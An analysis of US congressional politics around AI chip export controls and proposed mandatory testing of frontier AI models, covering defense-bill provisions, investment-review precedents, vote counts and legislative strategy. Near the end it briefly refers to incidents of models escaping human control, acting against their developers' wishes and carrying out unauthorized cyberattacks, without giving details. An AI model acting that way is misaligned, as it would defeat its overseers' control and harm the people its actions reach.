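| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and let Congress review sales of weaker ones | American chipmakers |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | American chipmakers |
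| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including machines made in allied countries | American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers |
| BLADE Act | Sanction foreign groups that copy American AI models | Anyone who does business with those groups |

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in December 2025. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a sale of advanced chips to China and to certify that the chips would not help China's military. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

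In January, Mast's committee approved a stricter version by 42 votes to 2 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). This version kept the review for chips like Nvidia's H200 and banned sales of more powerful ones, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Nvidia had once designed a chip to fall just below an export limit, so the bill also banned chips in the H200's class that came to market after January 1, 2026.

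The congressional review would give lawmakers limited power to block a sale. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale. If Congress did nothing for 30 days, the department could go ahead. Khawam notes that Congress reviews arms sales in much the same way, and that none of about 300 resolutions has ultimately blocked one. Lawmakers have more influence over arms sales before the formal notice, because the State Department generally holds off when a committee leader objects.

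The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chip smugglers. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group that supports it, companies would have to verify where their chips are, but the bill does not prescribe a technology and would let them use periodic on-site audits. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the government could require further safeguards within two years, such as features that resist tampering.

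The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies 150 days from enactment to adopt export controls like the American ones. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' exports. A single waiver could extend the deadline by 90 days, and the law would expire after five years. Its Senate sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

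BLADE also has sponsors from both parties. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in August with Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026), from Kim's office. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign groups that had copied closed American models without permission. The department would publish their names and restrict exports to them, and the president would have to freeze their American assets or explain to Congress why not. American developers could share evidence with the department but would not have to, so the only one of the four bills that concerns AI models would impose no requirements on the companies that build them.

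### What the final defense bill contains

Eastland, citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to put OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the final bill. BLADE is not among the three. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, agreed on December 3. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

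The negotiators made few changes. The OVERWATCH language would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; a version circulating in November would have made the ban permanent. The language is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centers. Toolmakers won a concession on the MATCH Act that would let them continue servicing restricted machines in China, but only with American permission.

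Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version of the defense bill in July because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version narrowly and mostly along party lines. The chip measures had wider support than the bill that would carry them. Senate leaders had put all three into a package of amendments by mid-July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

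### Why the opposition weakened

The White House opposed OVERWATCH at first. In January, its AI adviser, David Sacks, replied "Correct" to a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority. Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, because a ban would encourage China to develop its own. As of July, the administration had still not taken a public position on the three bills.

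In late October, the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had close ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, but Trump helped persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then both backed chip limits in the defense bill. The controversy probably weakened opposition more than it created support, since the 42 to 2 committee vote came nine months earlier.

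By early December, the White House had signaled it would support some of the measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*. Trump can accept a ban on Blackwell sales without reversing himself, because he has repeatedly said China should not have those chips. Within his cabinet, Bessent and Rubio had wanted tighter controls, while Lutnick saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

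Nvidia uses the rivalry with China to argue against the controls. Huang says a ban would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest remaining objection. But other technology companies want the ban. Anthropic's Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Each company's view of the national interest matches its commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

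Nvidia also has less to lose than it did a year ago, because it has stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software, which can track where chips are. This reversal is a reason for Congress to check carefully any similar claims that a testing mandate can't work.

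### What earlier defense acts kept and dropped

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggests that lawmakers could put the chip rules into the defense bill. West argues that Trump wants the bill's military spending and so "is going to have to sign" almost anything in it. But Trump vetoed a defense act in December 2020 over protections for social media companies and the renaming of military bases. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That act also set up a national program to coordinate AI research.

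A provision has to survive the final negotiations first, and many don't.

| Fiscal year of the act | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stronger review of foreign investment and a new export control law | Renewed penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecom company |
| 2024 | Rewards for finding flaws in military AI | A duty to report some investments in Chinese technology |
| 2025 | A few technology provisions | A broader AI package |
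| 2026 | Limits on American investment in Chinese technology | Priority for American buyers of AI chips |

The 2026 act is the most useful comparison because Congress kept one binding rule about China and dropped another. It dropped the GAIN AI Act, a proposal from Indiana Republican Jim Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate easily approved the proposal in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). Nvidia argued that no American customer faced a shortage, and the White House reportedly opposed the proposal after the company protested, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the proposal.

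The final bill did include the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, and FDD Action, a group that favors a hard line on China, counted it among the bill's main achievements. The measure lets the Treasury prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies that work on technologies such as AI and advanced chips, and require notice of others. The Senate passed a milder version by 91 to 6 in 2023, but Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the 2024 act.

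By 2025, McHenry had retired. The Treasury had begun enforcing similar limits under an order from President Biden, so investors were already complying with much of what the statute would require. Trump had also said in a February 2025 memorandum that he would consider expanding those limits. The GAIN AI Act had none of these advantages, and its cost fell mainly on a company whose chief executive had direct access to the president.

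A provision with strong votes in one chamber can therefore still fail if the White House or a powerful committee chair objects. But Congress does not simply follow the president on China. The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* notes that the 2026 compromise appeared days after the White House published a security strategy with softer language on China. Presidential support does not guarantee a provision's inclusion either, since the same negotiators left out the override of state AI laws that Trump wanted.

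Defense acts have done less on AI safety, and none has yet imposed general safety duties on AI developers. Johnson and Schumer tried to agree on an AI package for the 2025 act during the lame-duck session, but it never materialized, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The House version of the 2027 act would create a program for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department.

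### The 2018 reform of foreign investment review

A closer precedent for a testing mandate is the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Trump signed in August 2018 as part of the 2019 defense act. FIRRMA strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that checks whether foreign investments endanger national security.

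Before 2018, CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA extended review to some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also made filing mandatory for certain deals, though most filings are still voluntary.

CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Under the same schedule, if Northmere, the fictional developer, had to submit its model on April 3, 2027, it might not have a decision until August 1, three months after its planned release. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks the best models can complete would more than double over those 120 days. Congress could copy this law's structure, but AI reviews would need shorter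 deadlines.

The deadlines are also less firm in practice. When CFIUS needs more time, companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again to restart the review, because CFIUS may otherwise recommend blocking the deal. An agency reviewing AI models could put the same pressure on developers, so a testing law should limit resubmissions.

Companies have a good reason to file voluntarily. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government generally can't reopen it unless the companies gave false information or broke their commitments. A buyer that skips the review has no such protection. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without a review, and in 2019 CFIUS made it agree to sell the app.

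A testing law could offer developers similar protection. If Northmere passed its review, the Commerce Department could not use an export-control letter to halt the model over a danger the testers had already examined. After what happened to Anthropic in June, developers might value that certainty enough to accept a short review. The protection would need an exception for new evidence, because users often discover abilities and weaknesses testers missed.

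### How the reform won both parties

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced FIRRMA in the Senate in November 2017. They argued that Chinese investors were avoiding review by buying small stakes and forming joint ventures. The bill applied to investors from every country, but China was the main reason for it.

The sponsors also dropped a provision in their first draft that would have let CFIUS review some deals in which an American company shared technology with a foreign partner abroad. IBM and General Electric had objected that it would interfere with ordinary business. In 2018 Congress addressed the problem in a separate export control law instead, and the investment bill then faced far less opposition. Commerce used the export law eight years later to halt Anthropic's models. Few companies had expected the law to give the government that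 power.

Trump's support also mattered. In June 2018, he backed the bill after considering using emergency powers to restrict Chinese investment instead. By then the Senate Banking Committee had approved it unanimously, and the House had passed its own version by 400 to 2. Negotiators placed the reform in the defense act but removed the ZTE penalties, which Trump opposed.

But FIRRMA expanded an existing system. President Ford created CFIUS in 1975, and Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, when many members feared that Japanese companies would buy up American technology. The Reagan administration objected to an early version that also covered harm to "essential commerce." Congress narrowed the power to national security and left the final decision to the president. A first testing mandate would resemble the 1988 law more than FIRRMA, because the government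 now tests models only when their developers agree. Trump, too, might more readily accept a power to block models if it were narrow and he controlled it, though companies that fear political retaliation would like it less.

### What changes when the rule applies at home

Investment review already restricts what Americans do at home. A founder in California who wants to sell a chip company to a Chinese buyer may have to wait for the government's decision, but can avoid the review by selling to an American. Nvidia can likewise sell a Blackwell chip in Texas without government approval. A testing mandate would be different, because Northmere could not avoid it by choosing different customers.

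Members of Congress can also defend chip controls as a way to slow China, but to defend testing they have to explain why a delay to American models is small enough to accept. In January, the administration adopted a rule under which China could have bought almost 900,000 chips of the H200's class, roughly twice what Khawam says China's own factories were expected to make in 2026. Blocking those sales protects the advantage in computing power that accounts for much of the American lead. A member can still vote for both controls and testing. If tighter controls set Chinese labs back one more month, that would make up for the longest delay a 30-day review could cause.

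Courts give the government more room when a rule concerns foreigners. The investment law bars judges from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that the government must still show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, largely because China could otherwise collect Americans' data. An American developer that wants to release a model to Americans would have a stronger free speech claim, so a testing law would need clearer standards and faster access to a judge.

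A testing mandate would also take a different route through Congress. The chip bills needed Scott's approval because his Banking Committee oversees export controls. The mandate would fall mainly to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders would have to agree before it could go into a defense act. Sponsors could make it a better fit for such an act by limiting the tests to weapons and cyberattacks and assigning them to a security agency, as Gottheimer and Lawler do.

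A strict rule in a defense act can also be hard to undo. In the 1999 act, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons because it feared American companies were helping China improve its rockets. American satellite makers complained for years that they were losing foreign customers, but Congress did not let the president relax the rules until the 2013 act. Khawam argues that a fixed ban can outlast the reasons for it, while a review process can adapt. This argument supports giving a testing law an expiration date, as the MATCH Act has, and letting an agency update what it tests.

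Some Democrats already use the chip debate to argue for AI laws in general. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who supports all three chip measures, said after Huang's testimony that his conduct shows why Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation," AP reports. Some of the groups behind the chip bills also want safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which praised the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, endorsed OVERWATCH alongside FDD Action, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. But Republicans who break with Trump over chips can say they are tougher on China than he is, whereas if they broke with him over testing, he would accuse them of helping China.

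## Which bills and coalitions could pass in the new Congress

Democrats cannot pass a testing law in the new Congress without some Republicans who will risk that accusation. The number they need depends on whether Trump would sign the bill, and its terms will determine which Republicans they can win over. The table compares the seven main proposals. Five are bills that will expire on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Nobody has introduced the other two, which are drafts by the Senate negotiators and Anthropic.

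| Proposal | Who tests, and when | Who can stop a model | On what finding | If the government is silent | State AI laws | China provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, before release | Nobody, if the developer takes part | None | Unclear, because there is no deadline | Leaves them alone | Tests cover use by foreign adversaries |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed assessors at the largest developers, at least every six months | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays on sale | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None |
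| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has happened | The model stays on sale | No override reported | None reported |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, for 30 to 60 days before release | NSA, by recommending repairs | Dangerous hacking or weapons abilities | The release goes ahead after the deadline | No override reported | A companion bill bars Chinese open-weight models from government devices |
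| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | The company, and government auditors if Commerce sends them | The government, but the company can go to court | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Overrides them for certain severe risks | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and evaluators it pays, at regular intervals | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | The model stays on sale | Overrides much the same rules as the FRONTIER Act, plus some state powers to suspend models | None reported |
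| Superintelligence ban | A new AI department, before building and release | The new department | Superintelligence or its warning signs | The model stays off the market | No override reported | Export controls |

Only the American AI Security Act gives a government test both a deadline and consequences for the developer. But it would probably not let the NSA withdraw a model already on sale. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to withdraw such models but no government test. The two bills fit together fairly well, so a committee could combine the first bill's 30-day review before release with the second's emergency orders afterwards.

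Members of Congress often bring up China, but few of the texts deal with it. Saxena reported that Liccardo plans a bill to let American AI labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared testing protocols. The bill would not bind Chinese developers, but it could make their claims about their own testing easier to check.

### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto they need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if everyone votes, 31 in the House. Every Democrat who votes no adds one to these numbers.

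| Democrats voting no | Republican senators needed to end debate | Republican senators needed to override a veto | House Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| 3 senators, 10 representatives | 7 | 14 | 41 |
| 6 senators, 20 representatives | 10 | 17 | 51 |

House leaders can lose 41 Democrats on an ordinary vote and still have 218 votes. Absences can make a veto override slightly easier. On December 1, only 425 members voted on an energy permitting bill, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). At that turnout, an override would take 284 votes, including 25 Republicans if every Democrat voted for it. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule, but Trump could still veto any bill they passed.

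The election also removed some of the Republicans whom Democrats might have approached first. Senator Susan Collins of Maine lost, as did Representatives Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey and Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, according to The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Most of the remaining Republicans hold safer seats, where a primary challenger endorsed by Trump is a greater threat than a Democrat.

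### Republicans who have backed binding rules

Five Republican senators have sponsored or negotiated binding rules for AI developers. Hawley wrote the testing bill with Blumenthal. Thune and Cruz worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Jerry Moran of Kansas cosponsored the 2024 bill for a federal review office. John Kennedy of Louisiana wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it.

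With all 56 Democrats, these five would make 61 votes, enough to end debate but six short of overriding a veto. The five also want different things. Kennedy's bill requires no testing. Thune and Cruz's draft would preempt some state laws, and Hawley fought hard against the 2025 attempt to do that. A bill that wins Hawley's vote could therefore lose Thune's and Cruz's, and Democrats would have to replace them with senators who have not backed any such rule.

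A senator's opposition to preemption is also a poor predictor of support for federal rules. Rand Paul joined Hawley in opposing the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But when Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent on September 16, 2026, Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, and Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

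The list of Republican supporters in the House is further from the number needed to override a veto. Obernolte and Scott Franklin back the FRONTIER Act, and Erin Houchin of Indiana backed the June draft that came before it. Lawler introduced the NSA review bill, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the Kill Switch Act. Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline for another AI bill in November with two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Even if all six Republicans serve in the next House and agree on one bill, Democrats would need 25 more Republicans for an override.

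The full list is probably a little longer, since the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. But even if every cosponsor not named here were a Republican, the total would be less than half of 31. Supporters therefore don't have the votes to override a veto for now, so a testing law needs Trump to sign it or let it become law without his signature.

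### What each group would ask for

Most Democrats want testing or audits to be mandatory and want states to keep their stronger laws. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries* describes a letter asking party leaders to make both positions a condition for chairing a committee. The groups also want chairs to refuse money from the industry's political committees. Some new members would go further, including Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, who wants to ban superintelligence and set up an independent safety agency.

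Progressives may be tempted to wait for a better bill. Casar urged Democrats to wait on the permitting bill, arguing that they would have more leverage in January. Only 46 House Democrats voted for it, though opponents also had concerns about environmental and tribal protections. Casar might raise the same objection to an AI testing law that doesn't include a pause.

Populist Republicans distrust the AI companies. Hawley wants to hold them liable for reckless products and opposes letting them write the rules or escape antitrust law. Some House Republicans have expressed alarm without settling on a remedy. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida proposed a special session of Congress on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. At a House roundtable in April, Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction,"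 as AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports. Democrats would have to persuade these Republicans to vote for a particular test.

Security-minded Republicans are a larger group. Most of those on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for the chip bill that the White House then opposed. They would want tests for weapons and hacking, examiners with security clearances, and a measure aimed at China. They would probably refuse to let testers judge a model's effect on labor markets or civil liberties, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow. Some also reverse the competition argument. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, told the April roundtable that the United States could lose its advantage if Congress failed to deal with AI's main security problems.

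The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could bring some of these members together. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen House members have joined. They want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to help assess incidents as they happen, which would give members a shared account of the facts. But a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor or tell its members how to vote. Even if half of its first two dozen members were Republicans, a veto override would need 19 more Republicans.

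Both parties also have members close to the industry, who would ask for one national standard, private auditors and firm deadlines, and would reject an open-ended review. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission have received unusually large support from AI-linked donors and political committees. That support is a poor guide to what they will propose. Gottheimer accepted the backing of Leading the Future, which wants light rules, and then wrote the bill with the strictest test in Congress among those with deadlines.

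Businesses are also divided over regulation. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

The groups could probably agree on more than their speeches suggest. None of them has ruled out, in principle, any part of a short test for weapons and hacking that has a deadline and doesn't affect state laws about the use of AI. It will be harder for them to agree on preemption and on whether a test should also look for models that escape human control. Democrats and safety groups care more about that danger than most Republicans do, and the Hugging Face break-in makes it difficult for them to leave it out of a test.

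### Who will run the committees

Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been pending for more than a year. Her October framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that it met federal safeguards, and government experts would take part in continuous testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also wants a direct line to Beijing for AI emergencies, like the Cold War "red phone."

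Cruz would no longer control the committee's schedule, but as its senior Republican he could still persuade several colleagues to support or oppose a deal.

Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). His bill would keep the reporting of safety incidents voluntary, although most Democrats now want to require it. Belmore notes that Cruz blocked a different bill in September, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

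In the House, Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, which has the FRONTIER Act, and Zoe Lofgren of California is in line to chair the Science Committee. Both sit on the Democrats' AI commission. The commission's co-chairs called the June draft unfit even as a basis for discussion, so Trahan's rewrite will have to satisfy colleagues who rejected her last bargain.

Some Democrats would rather give AI to a new committee. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, which is created for a particular task, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said that taking AI from the existing committees "makes no sense," and Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, asked for details first, WFTV reported. Van Hollen then lost the December 1 vote for Senate Democratic leader to Schumer, who has not taken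 a position. Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a House panel as of October, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their authority.

A new committee would help only if it could write bills. House Democrats created a select committee on global warming in 2007 that could hold hearings but not send legislation to the floor, and the party's climate bill went through Energy and Commerce. In June 2002, the House set up a select committee to assemble a homeland security bill from the work of the regular committees. The House passed that bill the next month, and President Bush signed the final law in November. This model would suit AI, since the June AI draft alone would have gone to as many as eight House committees, but the 2002 committee was working on a bill the president wanted.

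Committee chairs will also be able to subpoena companies without Republican votes or Trump's signature. Judging by the statements collected in Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, members have so far promised to investigate Nvidia and government surveillance more than model testing. A committee could still learn some of what a testing law would reveal by demanding a developer's internal test results, but usually only after the model's release, and it could not order the developer to fix the model.

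### Why public support has not produced a law

Most Americans in both parties want more AI regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans agreeing, according to Hendrix. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast," AP reports. Republican members who vote for a testing bill can therefore say most of their own voters want Congress to do more.

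The midterms seem to have strengthened this case. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and a person angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether the NSA should test a model for 30 days. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. AP's account of the results puts high prices, the war with Iran and corruption first.

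Broad public support can also fail to sway votes in Congress. In early 2013, about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for all gun buyers. A Senate compromise to extend the checks won 54 votes that April, six short of the 60 needed to end debate. Its opponents were fewer than its supporters but more likely to punish a senator over the issue. AI companies and their donors have a similar advantage, because a testing law would affect them directly, while voters divide their attention among many issues.

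Congress's own methods have contributed to the failure of AI bills. In 2023, Schumer held nine AI forums, closed to the public and the press, where executives met senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that this secrecy helped defeat later bills because few people understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Open hearings would have created a better record, but Congress has held many since then, and none led to a law on frontier models. The bills mostly stopped because a leader or committee chair declined to schedule a vote, and polls have little effect on those decisions between elections.

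### A bill on its own

From January, Democrats will decide what reaches the floor in both chambers. This is the best reason to try a stand-alone bill, since the lack of a vote has stopped almost every proposal so far. Congress can also move quickly. In September, senators introduced the permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which runs to nearly 500 pages and changes several major environmental laws. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 less than two weeks later.

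But Trump had said he would sign the permitting bill. On election night he vowed to veto what the new majority sends him, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Thune promised that Senate Republicans would work with Trump against "Democrat extremism." In September Thune had said that Congress could regulate the worst AI threats without losing the race with China, but he has less reason to help pass such a bill when Democrats would get the credit.

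A stand-alone testing bill would most likely pass the House and then fall short of 60 votes in the Senate. If it did get 60, it would probably not survive a veto. Democrats may bring it to a vote anyway. Hickenlooper described the two years before the presidential election as an "audition" in which the party can show that it takes AI safety seriously. But a bill written to be vetoed could drive away Republicans such as Obernolte and Lawler, whose support Democrats would need to pass one that could become law.

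Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That could improve the proposals' chances of passing, but the framework does not ask for mandatory tests. Democrats would have to combine testing with something Trump does want, such as protections for children or limits on electricity costs, and hope that he accepts the whole package.

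### A rider on the defense act

Sponsors could instead attach a testing mandate to the defense act as a rider, which Trump could block only by vetoing the whole act. The people writing the act will also change. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, joined Romney and Jerry Moran in sponsoring the 2024 bill for a federal review office. If Cantwell and Pallone lead the committees responsible for AI, they will more likely support a testing rider than object to it.

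This route is slow because the 2027 defense act is nearly finished and the next one would probably not reach a final vote until December 2027. By then, at the pace METR measured, the best models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as they can now. Sponsors would therefore need to let an agency update the tests, because a list of dangerous abilities written in the spring could be out of date by the time the president signed the law.

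The rider would be most likely to fail in the last weeks of private negotiation. By custom, negotiators seek approval from the senior members of both parties on any committee that handles the rider's subject. For AI that would include Cruz, and Trump could ask him to refuse. Democratic leaders could overrule him, but they would then risk losing Republican votes for the defense bill. That could delay military pay and programs, and in past years negotiators have usually dropped a disputed provision rather than risk such a delay.

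Broad support early in the year would help a testing rider. The chip measures went into the final bill after a 42 to 2 committee vote, public backing from leaders of both parties and a scandal at the company that opposed them. No testing rider has had any of these yet. If Cantwell's committee approved one by a wide margin in the spring, negotiators would find it harder to treat it as an outside demand.

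### Testing in exchange for limited preemption

Companies want relief from state laws enough to accept federal requirements in return. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar based their talks on this kind of exchange, as did Obernolte and Trahan. Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, and that these measures could move quickly. A deal is also the only way for Trump to get the national standard he has asked for since 2025.

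The legislative details have improved since June. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had criticized the June draft, praised the FRONTIER Act for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions." She told AP in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress." ARI would accept narrow preemption under certain conditions, but it wants the government to examine models at first, because there is no market of independent private assessors yet. Private assessors could take over gradually as they prove themselves.

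Democrats will probably be the ones to break off this trade. They have just won full control of six more state governments, where they can pass AI laws without Republican support. The advocacy groups that wrote to Schumer and Jeffries oppose any override of stronger state rules. Trahan's rewrite moves toward the groups' position but loses most of the uniformity that companies want.

Pallone and Cantwell have been through a similar fight over privacy. In July 2022, Pallone's committee voted 53 to 2 to approve a national privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it protected people less than her state's law and did not bring it to the floor. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill expired, and Congress still has not passed a general privacy law.

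A smaller trade would have a better chance. Congress could require a federal test before release and bar states from adding their own tests, while leaving state rules on disclosure, incident reports and the use of AI in place. Companies would avoid the risk of several state reviews in a row, and states would give up a power that none of the three existing frontier laws uses. Congress could delay the ban on state tests until the federal testing office was open and had enough staff, so that models would not go untested in the meantime. Companies would still complain about differing state disclosure rules, and Cruz might decide that the deal gave them too little.

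### A narrow security review

The American AI Security Act would require less than the other testing proposals, and its main elements resemble steps Trump has already taken. In his June order, he asked developers for up to 30 days of early access and gave the NSA a leading role. He has also previously said he favors kill switches, according to Hindustan Times. Cruz says he wants to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, which overlaps with the bill's list of dangers. The bill's review would take at most 60 days, with approval by default afterwards, which is also easier to defend against the argument from competition with China than a license or a pause.

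Security-minded Republicans could support such a bill as a defense measure, especially if it were combined with the ban on Chinese models in government. Four of them in the Senate would be enough if every Democrat agreed. Trump might find it easier to sign if his own officials ran the review. The Reagan administration accepted similar terms in 1988 for the power to block foreign takeovers.

A bill is still most likely to fail because Trump won't sign it. He can argue that the voluntary system already gives him early access, so a statute would only add an obligation for companies he has promised not to hinder. The sponsors' best reply is that a law could also protect companies that pass the review from a sudden halt like the one in June. Developers might lobby Trump for that protection themselves, but granting it would mean giving up some of his freedom to act, which he has shown no wish to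 do.

Giving the NSA a role in testing could lose votes in both parties. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it. Surveillance was expected to continue until March 2027 under existing approvals, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress may therefore be debating the NSA's powers when Gottheimer asks it to add another. If six Democratic senators refused to expand the agency's role, he would need ten Republicans instead of four. Having CAISI receive the models and the NSA run only the classified tests would partly address this objection.

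Other Democrats may find the review too narrow, since it does not test for models that act against their developers' wishes. Adding that test would make the bill more useful after the summer's incidents without lengthening the review, but it would also give Republicans who dismiss talk of rogue AI a reason to object. Sponsors could describe the danger as unauthorized cyberattacks by a model, which is how most members of Congress learned of it.

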